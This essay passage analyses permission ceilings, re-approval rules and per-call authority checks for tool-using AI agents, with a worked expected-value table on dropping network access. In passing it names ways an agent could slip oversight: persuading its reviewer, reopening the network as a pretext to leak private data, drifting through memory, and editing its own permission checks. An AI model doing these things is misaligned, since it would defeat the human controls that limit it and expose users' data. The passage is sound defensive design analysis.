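In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) criticise safety frameworks for scheduling new assessments around training, since an agent's tools and prompts can change between rounds of training. Checking whether the model has changed wouldn't reveal these changes. They note that if an agent keeps revising its work and the quality of that work can't exceed some maximum, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. But a new tool might let the same model make revisions it couldn't make before, so its gains could speed up for a while. In their example, an agent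 writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check patches it couldn't check before.

This is a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed and add tools one at a time. They also assume that a fixed model ultimately limits what any scaffold can achieve. The approval problem doesn't depend on either claim, because a tool can add a dangerous option without making the agent better at its work.

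### A shrinking ceiling or a fresh approval

One way to deal with the package is to set a limit on the agent's authority that can only be tightened. If the limit excludes network access, the agent can install the package and draw its charts, but the system refuses any attempt to send data. Another way is to require new approval whenever the agent's configuration changes. Installing the package then suspends the original approval until the approver has considered the network access.

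Eisenach and colleagues use both rules. An agent in their system can write itself new tools, but those tools can use only the permissions it already holds. It can give the agents it creates only permissions that fall within its own, and it can't grant itself any. A person can still issue new permissions. A person must also approve files that contain instructions for building software. The approval applies to the exact text of the instructions and the scripts they call, so any edit to either withdraws it.

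The two rules treat an agent that gives up a permission very differently. Suppose an agent has used the network to look up exchange rates and could now drop that permission before it opens the private files. There is a 25% chance that it will need the network again, which would then be worth 8. If it keeps the permission, it faces an expected loss of $k$ from leaks, so keeping it is worth

$$0.25\cdot 8-k=2-k.$$

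Under a strict ceiling, the agent can never get the permission back. Dropping it is worth 0, so the agent should drop it only if $k$ is above 2.

Now suppose instead that every change needs a review, that each review takes 1 from the value of the work, and that the reviewer always agrees. The agent needs one review when it drops the permission and another if it has to ask for it back. Dropping the permission is worth

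$$-1+0.25\,(8-1)=0.75.$$

If only additions need a review, the agent avoids the first one, and dropping the permission is worth 1.75.

| Rule | Value of dropping the permission | The agent should drop it when *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling that can only shrink | 0 | 2 |
| Fresh approval after every change | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Fresh approval for additions only | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The strict ceiling gives the strongest protection once the agent has dropped the permission, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep the permission longer, because the option to use it later has value. Requiring approval for every change can have the same drawback. If each review reduced the value of the work by more than 1.6, the agent would keep the permission even longer than under the ceiling. It makes more sense to let agents drop permissions freely and require approval only for adding or regaining one,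 unless the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

Designers can also take the choice away from the agent. Eisenach and colleagues run software builds in stages. Any stage that handles private material has no network access, and no later stage can regain it. If the agent finds it forgot to download something, the system treats this as a mistake in the plan and doesn't reconnect. This is inconvenient for an agent that plans badly, but it prevents the agent from using a forgotten download as a reason to reopen the network, which could leak private data.

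### What counts as a change?

Fresh approval works only if someone decides which changes matter. GPT-4o adopted 243 new prompts in its nine runs. If approval had depended on the exact text, a person would have had to read all of them, including those that only replaced one adjective with another. At five minutes each, this would take about 20 hours, and a tired reviewer might miss an important edit. Deciding how to treat memory is harder. If it counts as part of the configuration, approval lapses every time the agent makes a note, but leaving it out lets an agent keep its approval while its memories change how it behaves, as seems to have happened in Tallam's experiment.

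A ceiling on authority avoids this difficulty because it applies only to edits that change what the agent is allowed to do. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against an agent that misuses the permissions it already has. If the bookkeeper has write access to the ledger and becomes careless, every wrong entry it makes is within its authority.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authority each time an agent calls a tool, instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. If the agent in the example tried to send chart data to an outside service, the system would check whether the person who asked for the report had authorised this transmission for this task. The check would apply regardless of when the agent gained the ability to send the data or whether anyone had noticed the new package. Surapani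 and colleagues also hold that authority should only narrow as one agent passes it to another, so these checks would work alongside a ceiling.

To limit how often people have to decide, Eisenach and colleagues let agents act without review when the system can undo the action or has limited in advance what the action can affect. For other actions, a second model reviews the proposal and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. The system asks a person only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. However, both models could make the same mistake, and then the system would not ask a person.

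None of these arrangements can constrain an agent that can edit the checks. In Lin and colleagues' terms, the agent must be able to change its tools but not its permission system. Eisenach and colleagues therefore keep permission records where ordinary agents can't write to them. They have proved, under stated assumptions, that several individual checks work as intended, but not that the whole system is safe. The ceiling also depends on the judgement of the person who sets it. Someone who gives one agent both private files and unrestricted network access has already authorised the combination that the approver in the example failed to consider.
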